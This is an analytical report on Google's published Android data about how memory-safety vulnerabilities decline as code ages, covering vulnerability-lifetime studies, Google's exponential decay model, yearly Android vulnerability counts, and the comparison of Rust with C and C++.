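# Google's Android data on how memory-safety vulnerabilities decline as code ages

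## Sparse or dense vulnerabilities, and Google's first figures on code age (to 2021)

Android, Google's operating system for phones and other devices, contains tens of millions of lines of C and C++ code. Between 2021 and 2025 the Android team published a series of figures on memory-safety vulnerabilities, a class of security flaw, in that code. The central finding is that old code has far fewer of these flaws than new code. Google (2024) put the vulnerability density of five-year-old code, meaning its vulnerabilities per million lines of code (MLOC), at 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Google calculated this range from the average time that known vulnerabilities had survived, assuming that their number decays exponentially, rather than by counting flaws in old and new files.

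Based on this finding, Google decided to write new code in languages that rule out memory-safety flaws and leave most of the old code alone, expecting the whole class of flaws to gradually disappear. Vander Stoep (November 2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that these flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

### What memory safety means

A memory-safety vulnerability is a security flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the space it set aside. For example, it might reserve room for a 20-character name, then copy in a 50-character one without checking the length. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which might hold a record of what the user is allowed to do. In a use-after-free, the program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, although something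 else may occupy it by then. An attacker who controls the data involved can sometimes take over the program. *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, dates the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972.

C and C++ allow such flaws because they leave memory management to the programmer, who decides when to reserve memory and when to release it. This gives the programmer speed and direct access to the hardware, but mistakes are easy to make, especially in large programs that do several things at once.

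A memory-safe language prevents most of these flaws by design. Java and Kotlin rely on a runtime, software that manages memory for the programmer. This suits apps but not the lowest layers of an operating system, which need close control of the machine. Rust, a newer language, does much of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler rejects code that breaks strict rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory and how long that memory stays valid. Other checks, made while the program runs, stop it from reading or writing past the end of a list. These languages don't prevent other kinds of flaws, such as a missing password check.

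### Sparse or dense

The benefit of fixing vulnerabilities one at a time depends on how many there are. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this point in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, published in *The Atlantic* in May 2014 during a debate over whether the US National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it found or keep them for attacks. Schneier argued that if vulnerabilities are sparse, defenders can find and fix most of them, and a fix may well stop an attacker who had found the same one from using it. If they are plentiful, he argued, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so a patch barely reduces the other side's supply.

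Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, but that some were harder to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. He took this as a reason to disclose and fix almost every vulnerability.

That August, the security researcher Dan Geer addressed the question at the Black Hat conference, using the word "dense" where Schneier had written "plentiful". In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) argued that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and publish them all. Geer believed the supply could be depleted, which the plan requires, though he allowed that code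 written by machines might change his mind.

Vulnerabilities are sparse if there are few enough that finding and fixing them noticeably depletes the supply, and dense if there are too many for that. Which term applies depends on how fast flaws are found and fixed as well as how many there are. Six thousand flaws are dense for a team that fixes ten a year, but sparse for one that fixes three thousand. This is partly why Aggarwal and Singh could reopen Geer's question in 2026 in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, using AI bug-finding as evidence that vulnerabilities are dense.

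Nobody can directly count latent vulnerabilities, those in the code that no defender has yet found, but the overlap between independent searches gives an estimate. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count frogs in a pond, and Geer (2015) suggested using it for software in *The Undiscovered*. If the first search finds n₁ vulnerabilities, the second finds n₂, and m are in both, the total is about n₁ × n₂ / m.

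Geer's frog numbers can be read as counts of vulnerabilities. One team finds 41, another finds 62, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 62, or about a tenth, which suggests that it found about a tenth of all the vulnerabilities. That gives a total of about 424, or 377 with a standard correction for small samples. The two teams found 97 between them, so by the corrected estimate about 280 remain undiscovered.

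The method assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find, but some are trivial to find and others nearly impossible. Searchers also differ in skill, and Geer noted that the best of them do not disclose what they find. If two teams both find the easy flaws, their results will overlap heavily and the formula will underestimate the total. For the same reason, the double discovery of Heartbleed is weak evidence that vulnerabilities are scarce. Geer cited one remedy from earlier work on design reviews, which is to sort flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. He knew of no one who had tried either this method or the next on latent vulnerabilities.

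A second method, removal-capture, needs no overlap between catches. Hunters make two hunts of equal effort and keep what they catch, n₁ animals in the first and n₂ in the second. If each hunt takes the same fraction of the animals left, the drop from n₁ to n₂ gives that fraction, and the starting population is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). Geer pointed out that years of patches to one program amount to a series of such hunts. A falling rate of patches would suggest that flaws are running out, while a steady rate would suggest that they are too dense to deplete.

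### Does old code get safer?

An early search for such a decline found little evidence of one. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla took vulnerabilities from a US government index and dated each by the oldest affected version listed there. He then measured how quickly people found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, as the systems aged. Neither linear nor exponential fits showed a significant decline. When he instead grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He could not rule out a constant rate, which would imply an effectively infinite supply of flaws.

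Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered him with more accurate dates. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first and whose public archive records every change. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. They traced each of 140 known vulnerabilities by hand through the old source code to find the version that had introduced it.

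Eighty-seven of the 140 were already present in version 2.3. Later changes could not add to that set, so it was a closed population. People reported 58 of these vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a much larger drop than chance would explain. From these counts, the removal formula gives an original population of about 112, of which searchers had found roughly three quarters. Ozment and Schechter's estimate was 67.6%, using a model from reliability engineering that was the only one of seven to fit their data acceptably. By either estimate, the remaining vulnerabilities were declining, but slowly, as half of the known ones in the original code took at least 2.6 years to find. Exponential models, which Google later relied on, did not fit the data.

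Their tables also allow a rough comparison of old and new code. From version 3.1 onward, lines unchanged since version 2.3 made up 61 to 66% of OpenBSD but accounted for 29 of the 60 vulnerabilities discovered. Newer code therefore had about twice as many known vulnerabilities per line. That gap is in the same direction as Google's but much smaller, though "newer" here includes code up to seven years old.

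The study could not measure how much effort went into finding vulnerabilities, so fewer reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking. The highest known density in the study, 33 vulnerabilities per million lines of code, was in code new in version 2.4, which introduced encryption software of the kind that attracts bug hunters. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

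*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) explains that reliability models commonly assume easy defects are found first, leaving only the hard ones in mature software. A decline in discoveries could therefore also mean that searchers have found what their current tools can detect, while many vulnerabilities remain for better tools to find.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, up to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630. They dated each vulnerability by looking up when a developer had last edited the lines that its fix changed, rather than by reading old code by hand. Where those lines had different dates, they calculated results for both the latest and the earliest. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduces it to the change that fixes it. Using the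 latest date, the median lifetime was 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox.

In both programs, the density of known vulnerabilities fell with almost every release because developers fixed existing code. The density in newly added code fluctuated without steady improvement, so Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Part of the decline is an artefact, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They could count only flaws found by 2020, and people had little time to search a release from 2019. Its density will rise as people find more of its flaws. This matters much less for releases from the early 2000s, which people had spent well over a decade searching.

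### Google's 2021 figures

Google's blog post *Rust in the Android platform* (6 April 2021) addressed the same question for a much larger body of code. Memory-safety flaws consistently made up about 70% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities, despite heavy investment in finding and containing them. Google had also traced Android's memory bugs, a wider category than vulnerabilities, to the changes that introduced them, and found that about half were less than a year old.

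That puts the median age of Android's known memory bugs at about a year, close to the Firefox figure. Google's explanation was that people find and fix bugs over time, so code they maintain but no longer actively develop should contain fewer and fewer.

The figure is suggestive, but it does not give the density of bugs in new code, because Google did not say how much of Android was less than a year old. If a tenth of the code was that new, half of the bugs would mean a density nine times that of the rest, but if a third was, the density would be only twice as high. The figure also covers only known bugs, so it leaves out flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, and testing that concentrates on recent changes would make bugs look younger than they are.

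Even so, the age data settled a practical choice for Google. The post conceded that a new language does not fix the bugs already in C and C++ code, and Google judged that rewriting that code would be infeasible even if every engineer on the Android team worked on nothing else. The age data made this less of a problem, because the existing flaws in old code appeared to be declining through ordinary maintenance. New flaws came each year from new code, for which Google could still choose the language.

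The alternatives also had limits. Android already ran every process in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a compromised program can reach. Sandboxes use memory and processing time, and they protect less well when bugs are dense, because an attacker can chain several to break out. Automated testing finds a memory bug only if the test triggers it. It also found bugs faster than people could fix them, and in complex C and C++ code often only a few people could write or review the fix.

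Here Google came close to Geer's distinction without using his terms. It argued that detection works best when bugs are rare enough for each dangerous one to get urgent attention, so prevention has to come first. Java and Kotlin already protected much of Android but were unsuitable for its lower layers, where Rust could be used and match the performance of C and C++. By the time of the post, Google had spent 18 months adding Rust support to Android's open-source code and had a few early projects under way. It expected extending Rust to more of the operating system to take years.

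## The 2022 lifetimes study and Google's 2024 decay model

To predict how quickly old code gets safer, Google needed to know how long vulnerabilities survive in it. Cook (2016), in *Security bug lifetime*, found that 557 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which is also the core of Android, had lasted about five years on average. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, extended the measurement to eleven large open-source C and C++ projects, including Linux, the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and the encryption library OpenSSL.

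### How long known vulnerabilities live

The US government's public database listed 11,959 vulnerabilities in these projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues matched 5,914 of them to the code changes that fixed them. It was harder to work out when each flaw had entered the code, so they estimated the date. For each fix, they looked up when developers had last changed the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. They then averaged these dates, giving more weight to changes that came up more often.

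Developers or other researchers had already identified the change responsible for 1,171 vulnerabilities, so the estimates could be checked against these cases. The estimates were 117 days too long on average, against a true mean of 1,248 days. Taking the most recent date, as an earlier study had done, gave lifetimes 347 days too short. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in groups. For a group of 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error was about 176 days either way.

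Shi and colleagues, using the most recent date, had found a median lifetime of 308 days for Firefox vulnerabilities, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,082. The choice of method may explain part of the difference.

Across all projects, the 5,436 vulnerabilities the researchers could date had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and a median of 1,078 days. The mean was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL. Within Linux, Firefox and Chromium, memory flaws lasted about as long as other kinds, so it is reasonable to apply the overall figures to memory safety.

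The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that appears when every flaw has the same chance of being fixed each year, regardless of its age. On the fitted curve, 51% of vulnerabilities are fixed within 1,081 days and 90.4% within 3,520 days, while the actual shares were 50% and 90%. The fit was good up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. Few projects have much code older than that.

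### Google's decay model

The Android team used this result in Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), a blog post that set out why writing new code in safe languages works faster than people expect. If lifetimes are exponential, the vulnerability density of code falls with its age *a*:

density at age *a* = density in new code × e^(−a/τ)

τ (tau) is the mean lifetime. With the study's τ of 4.1 years, vulnerability density is lower in five-year-old code than in new code by a factor of e^(5/4.1), or 3.4. With 2.5 years, the value for Android and Chromium, the factor is e², or 7.4. The formula assumes that programmers wrote equally flawed code five years ago and that all flaws are equally likely to be found.

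The same assumptions give an equation for the whole codebase:

change in stock per year = inflow − stock/τ

The inflow is the number of new vulnerabilities per year, and the stock is the number in the code at a given moment. Developers continuously find and fix vulnerabilities at a rate of 1/τ of the current stock per year. If the inflow is 100 a year and τ is 2.5 years, the stock settles at 250, where fixes balance additions. If the inflow stops, the stock shrinks by 33% in the first year and by 86% in five years.

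These results depend heavily on τ, which varies widely between projects. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a mean age of about eight years. The table shows the formulas' results for four values of τ, assuming exponential decay.

| Source of the lifetimes | τ in years | Density in new code relative to five-year-old code | Stock gone one year after inflow stops | Stock gone after five years |
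|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android and Chromium | 2.5 | 7.4 times | 33% | 86% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, all projects | 4.1 | 3.4 times | 22% | 70% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, OpenSSL | 7.1 | 2.0 times | 13% | 50% |
| *more views on curl vulnerabilities* | 8 | 1.9 times | 12% | 46% |

Large projects can't stop writing C++ overnight, so Google simulated a gradual transition. In the simulation, the codebase doubles every six years, τ is 2.5 years, and new code moves to memory-safe languages over ten years along an S-shaped curve. By the final year, the codebase had more memory-unsafe code than at the start but significantly fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities.

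The stock equation explains this result, which Google called counterintuitive. The stock depends on how fast developers write unsafe code, not on how much already exists. If the team in the earlier example halves its inflow to 50 a year, the amount of unsafe code keeps growing, but the stock falls towards a new balance of 125. It drops from 250 to 209 after one year and to 142 after five.

Jeff Vander Stoep, who co-wrote the post, said on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast (*A Little Bit of Rust Goes a Long Way*) that the team built the simulation because Android's results were better than expected. He said the simulation's output largely matched those results. The match shows that exponential decay could explain the results, but it isn't independent evidence of decay, because the team built decay into the simulation.

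Google concluded that rewriting code brings less benefit as the code ages. In the model with τ at 2.5 years, replacing a million lines of five-year-old C++ removes about a seventh as many flaws as writing a million new lines in a safe language prevents. Google recommended investing instead in making Rust work alongside existing C++, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this purpose. On the podcast, Vander Stoep added that a rewrite can bring back bugs unrelated to memory, which make up about a third of the total even in unsafe code. He also stressed that the decay happens only if developers keep fixing the bugs they find.

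Age alone is a rough guide to which code is worth rewriting, though. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, most of them not known to be vulnerabilities. They lasted 1.4 years on average in graphics code but 4.0 years in code for SCTP, a less common network protocol. Old code that few people test may still be worth replacing.

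### Flaws that nobody has found

These lifetimes come only from flaws that someone found and fixed. An undiscovered flaw has no recorded lifetime, so it can't raise the average, however old it is.

In a hypothetical example, developers have stopped adding flaws to two codebases, A and B. Each contains 1,000 flaws that current methods can find, with a mean lifetime of 2.5 years. B also contains 1,000 that current methods never find. In both, developers fix 330 flaws in the first year, 221 in the second and 865 over five years. The recorded lifetimes are identical, and Geer's removal formula, applied to the first two years, gives an original population of 1,000 for both. After five years, A has 135 flaws left and B has 1,135, so the density has fallen by a factor of 7.4 in A but only 1.8 in B.

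The hidden flaws do little harm as long as attackers use the same methods as defenders. But if a better method arrives, B suddenly has more findable flaws than it had at the start. AI bug-finding tools tested old code in this way in 2026.

Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, raised this objection with Vander Stoep, comparing the 2022 study to a search under a lamp post. Vander Stoep replied that Google had seen the same pattern in its own code before the study appeared, and that every other source the team checked was consistent with it. One was a study of fuzzing (automated testing with generated inputs), in which finding more vulnerabilities took exponentially more resources. He argued that people find flaws at a rate proportional to their density, as in an Easter egg hunt.

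Google's internal data make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of public databases, but they too include only flaws that people found. The increasing effort that fuzzing requires, like any decline in discoveries, could simply mean that the remaining flaws are harder to find. Vander Stoep's most useful evidence concerned the kernel, where developers had fixed almost half of the vulnerabilities long before anyone recognised them as vulnerabilities. Ordinary maintenance therefore removes many flaws that security researchers haven't noticed, though somebody still had to notice each one as a bug.

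Researchers can put a limit on what a particular search has missed. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that a fuzzer's next input will make the program do something new. This is also an upper limit on the probability that the input reveals a new vulnerability. But the limit applies only to the kind of inputs that this fuzzer generates, and a different method might find flaws immediately.

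Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. He starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of flaw. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a large program has no flaws left, but it can't be used to estimate how many a particular program contains, so it can't distinguish codebase A from codebase B.

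Counting only fixed flaws also makes the estimate of τ too low for flaws that people can find. As Qu points out, a bug introduced in 2022 can't yet have a recorded lifetime of ten years. In a growing codebase, young flaws outnumber old ones, which lowers the average age of fixed flaws. If the number of flaws introduced each year doubles every six years, as the amount of code does in Google's simulation, a recorded mean of 2.5 years implies a true τ of about 3.5. The density in five-year-old code would then be about four times lower than in new code, rather than 7.4 times.

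### Rising lifetimes and the effect of fuzzing

Alexopoulos and colleagues reported that the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities fixed in a given year was rising by about 43 days per year, which Google's post did not mention. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and the web server httpd, but Firefox showed no trend.

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations for the growing mean lifetime. The optimistic one was that developers were introducing fewer flaws than they fixed, so more of their fixes dealt with old flaws. The pessimistic one was that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, and the flaws were getting older along with the code. The researchers expected the optimistic explanation to change the shape of the lifetime distribution. The distribution stayed exponential as its mean grew, so they judged the pessimistic explanation more likely.

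This casts doubt on treating τ as a constant. If the mean lifetime keeps rising, the number of remaining vulnerabilities will fall more slowly than a model with a fixed τ predicts. It doesn't refute Google's strategy, which aims to cut the inflow of new vulnerabilities described in the pessimistic explanation.

The researchers also looked for an effect of modern fuzzing tools, which came into wide use around 2016. They expected lifetimes to rise at first, as the tools uncovered very old flaws, and then to fall as new ones were caught early. Because memory flaws are the natural targets of fuzzing, they compared the lifetimes of these flaws with those of other vulnerabilities in Linux from 2011 to 2020. Both groups followed the same trend, with no sign of the expected rise and fall.

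One reason may be that fuzzing keeps improving and finding old flaws. Of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the set with known dates, four were memory flaws in Linux that each lasted more than 13 years. The fuzzer syzkaller found two of them in code for USB devices. Researchers reported one batch of flaws in that code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different tool then found more. The USB code is a small, real example of codebase B, since each new method found flaws that earlier searches had missed.

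The data may also explain the missing effect. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by syzkaller, but most never entered the vulnerability database, partly because the fixes came before the next release. Qu's larger set of kernel bugs does show faster discovery, which Qu attributes partly to fuzzing. Developers fixed 31% of the bugs introduced in 2014 within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. However, the 2022 figure will fall as people find more of that year's bugs.

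### Does some code mature?

The 2022 study's best support for Google's decay model comes from comparing the ages of vulnerabilities and code. In the four projects where Alexopoulos and colleagues made this comparison, vulnerabilities were younger on average, when developers fixed them, than the code as a whole. The gap widened over time in some projects, notably Chromium. The researchers interpreted this to mean that parts of the code mature, so that people stop finding vulnerabilities there but keep finding them elsewhere at a similar mix of ages.

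One objection is that people find nothing in the oldest code because nobody looks there. Alexopoulos and colleagues accepted that new code may get extra attention, but did not believe that people search old code very differently from even older code. Their judgement is plausible, but they had no data on where people searched. They suggested repeating the study some years later to see whether lifetimes had stopped rising.

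Vander Stoep said on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast that the team wasn't aiming for zero vulnerabilities, since a well-designed system should survive a single one, though not necessarily a chain of them. A large drop in the vulnerabilities that attackers can find is therefore valuable, even if others remain hidden in old code.

### Are most vulnerabilities in new code?

Google wrote that the 2022 study had found that the "vast majority" of vulnerabilities were in new or recently modified code. The study's figures don't support this if "recently" has its ordinary meaning. Half of the known vulnerabilities had been in the code for about three years or more when developers fixed them. About a fifth lasted less than a year, and 30% lasted more than five years.

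A later Linux study had similar results. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, found that over 89% of fixes came more than a year after the flaw. They counted each flaw once for every affected kernel release they tracked, so delays in bringing fixes to older releases lengthen the measured lifetimes. But even in the newest release they studied, the median lifetime was about three years.

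New code can have the highest density of vulnerabilities without containing most of them, because there is much more old code. The decay model depends only on the difference in density, so the exaggeration doesn't undermine it. But the exaggeration does matter to anyone deciding how much old code to search.

Google's own figures also do not match well. In 2021 Google reported that about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old. If lifetimes were exponentially distributed with an average of 2.5 years, only a third would be. The 2021 figure covers bugs in general, which developers may fix sooner than vulnerabilities, so the two figures may describe different things.

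Another possibility is that the decay rate falls over time instead of staying constant, as it would in exponential decay. Qu's kernel bugs have this pattern, with a mean lifetime of 2.1 years but a median of 0.7, about half the median of an exponential distribution with the same mean. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports a roughly exponential pattern for bugs in Java and Python projects, but with a spike of same-day fixes that suggests a more complex model.

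A mixture of easy and hard flaws would reconcile Google's two figures. If 60% of new flaws have a mean lifetime of 0.8 years and the other 40% a mean of five years, the overall mean is about 2.5 years, and half of the flaws last less than a year. The density in five-year-old code is 6.7 times lower than in new code, close to Google's 7.4. Because the easy flaws disappear quickly, about 80% of the stock are hard ones. If no new flaws were added, 70% of the stock would be gone in five years, instead of 86%.

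## Android's vulnerability counts and the Rust comparison (2019 to 2025)

Android is the largest test so far of whether changing the language of new code reduces memory-safety vulnerabilities in an old codebase. Google (2022) reported that known memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023. By September 2024, Google had counted 27 for that year and projected a full-year total of 36. For 2025, Vander Stoep reported only that memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all known Android vulnerabilities.

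| Year | Known memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all known Android vulnerabilities | Other kinds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | about 158 |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 | – |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 114 |
| 2025 | – | below 20% | – |

The last column follows from the other two. In 2019, for example, 223 was 76% of about 293, which leaves 70.

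The counts cover flaws of critical or high severity in Android's security bulletins, the lists of fixes that Google publishes for device makers. Vander Stoep estimated on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast that Google finds about half of them and outsiders report the rest. Flaws that developers catch before release generally don't appear. The counts therefore measure the flaws found in released code each year rather than the total it contained.

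The 2025 share is hard to interpret without a vulnerability count. If Android had 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities again that year, more than 144 vulnerabilities of other kinds would put the share below 20%.

### What changed in the code

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. At first this meant Java and Kotlin, and Rust support came later. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language. In its lower layers, where the choice is between Rust, C and C++, Rust made up only 21% of new code.

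In the systems code that Google writes itself, C++ grew by far more lines than Rust each year until 2022. The two grew by about the same amount in 2024, and Rust grew slightly more in the first nine months of 2025. By then Android had about five million lines of Rust, up from 1.5 million in late 2022. Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024.

### The other vulnerabilities

While memory-safety vulnerabilities declined, the number of known vulnerabilities of other kinds more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and in 2024 it was still about 60% above the 2019 level. Google acknowledged in 2022 that the total number of vulnerabilities had stayed at around 20 a month for four years.

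It replied that memory-safety flaws are the most dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Over several years, they also accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used. A memory-safety flaw can let an attacker run code inside a process and reach everything that process can, including other processes to attack next, while a flaw in a permission check typically exposes one kind of information, and only to an app already on the device.

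The figure for actual attacks is the most persuasive of these, because Google assigns the severity ratings itself. It combines several years, so it can't show whether attackers are turning to other flaws as memory-safety flaws become rarer. Attackers do still use memory-safety flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48543* (2025) records attacks using a use-after-free in the Android Runtime, the software that runs Java and Kotlin apps.

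### Did the new languages cause the decline?

Google noted in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation, but it considered the change of language a major factor. In 2024 it wrote that the results were even better than those in its simulation, possibly because it had also made its C and C++ code safer.

The decline is almost too steep for the decay model to explain. With Google's average lifetime of 2.5 years, the annual count would have fallen to about 67 in 2022 and 30 in 2024 if developers had added no memory-safety flaws after 2019. The actual counts were 85 and 36, even though developers were still writing plenty of C++. To match the 2022 count, the inflow of new flaws would have had to drop by almost 90% immediately in 2019.

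The number of flaws fell faster from 2023 to 2024 than the model allows. Starting from more than 85 flaws in 2023, the model predicts at least 57 in 2024, even if no new ones were introduced.

A shorter average lifetime would explain some of this, as would an unusual starting point. Vander Stoep said that the counts had been rising before 2019, perhaps because Google had become better at searching for vulnerabilities or at rewarding people who searched for them. Google attributed the 2023 rise to an unusually high number of reports. Other changes may also have lowered the counts.

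**Hardened allocators.** Android's default allocator, the software that gives programs their memory, is Scudo. It puts guard pages around large blocks, so a program that overruns a block crashes instead of overwriting other data. This should reduce successful attacks, but not the number of vulnerabilities in the bulletins. Google rates severity as if such protections were off, according to the August 2025 bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN505* (2025). Scudo may even raise the count, because crashes are easier to notice than silent corruption.

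Android 11 introduced a protection that did remove flaws. C and C++ programs now automatically fill new memory with a known value, so they cannot use whatever was there before. Google had traced 3 to 5% of Android's vulnerabilities to uninitialised memory, or about 9 to 15 of the 2019 total. That is at most about a tenth of the fall between 2019 and 2022.

More fuzzing should raise the vulnerability count at first, as it uncovers old flaws, and then lower it, as developers catch new flaws before release. Google expanded its fuzzing of Android during these years. It also runs a fuzzing service for other people's open-source software, and Google (2024) credited the service with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects.

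Android's earlier history is evidence against fuzzing and hardening as the main cause of the decline. In 2015, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of serious flaws in Android's media code. The Android team responded with every defence it had, and eventually split one large media process into about 14 smaller ones. Exploits for Android became more expensive, but the number of known memory-safety vulnerabilities kept rising until 2019. It is still possible that fuzzing took several years to find enough of the old flaws to lower the count.

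**Reporting and rewards.** A change in reporting rules should cause a sudden break in the counts and affect all kinds of vulnerability. In May 2023, Google stopped assigning CVEs, the identifiers used in public vulnerability databases, to most moderate-severity flaws (Google, 2023). It also raised its top reward to $15,000 and began grading reports on their detail. These changes can't explain the fall before 2023, and the counts already exclude moderate-severity flaws.

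A general drop in reporting could explain part of the fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities from 85 in 2022 to 36 in 2024. Vulnerabilities of other kinds fell by 28% over the same period. If memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been 61 in 2024, so a general drop would account for about half of the fall. However, Google (2025) reported that its reward programme for Android and Google devices received 8% fewer submissions in 2024, but 2% more critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. That programme covers more than the Android platform, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

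In mid-2025 Google moved most fixes to quarterly bulletins, as Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) explains. *Bad news for custom ROMs*, from heise online, reports no vulnerabilities in the July bulletin and 119 in September's. The new schedule makes monthly figures misleading, but there is no obvious reason it would change the share of memory-safety flaws over a whole year.

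Security researchers may have shifted their attention from memory-safety flaws to other kinds. In that case, the memory-safety count should fall and the count of other vulnerabilities should rise, with little change in the total. This is roughly what happened between 2019 and 2022, when memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 138 and others rose by 88. More Java code, with its own mistakes, could have had the same effect. But a shift in attention doesn't explain why both counts fell after 2022.

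The record has no comparison group, such as a similar operating system with the same fuzzing, protections and rewards but no change of language. Vander Stoep said on the podcast that projects making less of a switch weren't seeing the same decline, but he gave no figures for them. A comparison within Android would also help. If the new languages caused the decline, parts of Android that still receive a lot of new C++ should keep producing new flaws, while the flaws found elsewhere should be getting older. Checking this would require data on how the flaws' ages changed from year to year. Google has published an average lifetime and, in 2021, the share of memory bugs less than a year old, but its posts don't show the yearly change.

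### Comparing Rust with C and C++

Comparing the languages directly avoids some of these problems. In one small example, Android replaced its software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, with a Rust version. Vander Stoep recalled that within days, people reported about four memory-safety vulnerabilities in the old software, none of which affected the new version.

In November 2025, Vander Stoep published an estimate for the whole platform. Google's historical data showed about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. Google knew of one in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. He described this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction, though dividing the two figures gives 5,000.

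The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Scudo's guard pages made it impossible to exploit and helped Google find it by turning the overflow into a crash. Vander Stoep wrote that the flaw never reached a public release, but OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists Android 16 as affected. Google had assigned the CVE partly to track the fix through its release channels, which may explain the listing. The estimate includes the flaw whether or not it reached a public release.

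A density based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up independently, finding one is consistent with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6 at the 95% confidence level. Over five million lines, that is about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than Google's figure for C and C++.

### Time to find the flaws

People have also had less time to find flaws in Android's Rust code. About 70% of it was less than three years old in late 2025, while people had been examining much of the C and C++ for over a decade.

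The decay model gives a rough correction for flaws not yet found. With an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, people find 70% of the flaws in new code within three years. If Android's Rust grew steadily after 2022, and the earlier lines were three to five years old by late 2025, people should have found about half of its flaws. That doubles the estimate to 0.4 per MLOC, with an upper limit of about 2.1. Using the 4.1-year average lifetime from Alexopoulos and colleagues raises the estimate to 0.5.

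The correction is small compared with the gap between the languages. But it assumes that people search Rust code as hard as C++ code and find its flaws as easily, and it can't account for flaws that current methods never find.

A comparison of C++ and Rust written in the same years would need no such correction. Google hasn't given one for vulnerabilities, but it has for rollbacks, where developers undo a change that caused problems. Medium and large changes were rolled back about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Many of the same developers work in both languages, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap. The type of work might explain it, if changes to old C++ are more likely to break something than new Rust components are.

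### Where does the figure of 1,000 come from?

Vander Stoep didn't explain how Google calculated the figure for C and C++, so it is more doubtful than the one for Rust. It probably comes from the 2022 post, in which Google put the historical density at more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in many C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC. These components are unlikely to be typical, because they handle data from outside the device and so attract both attackers and researchers.

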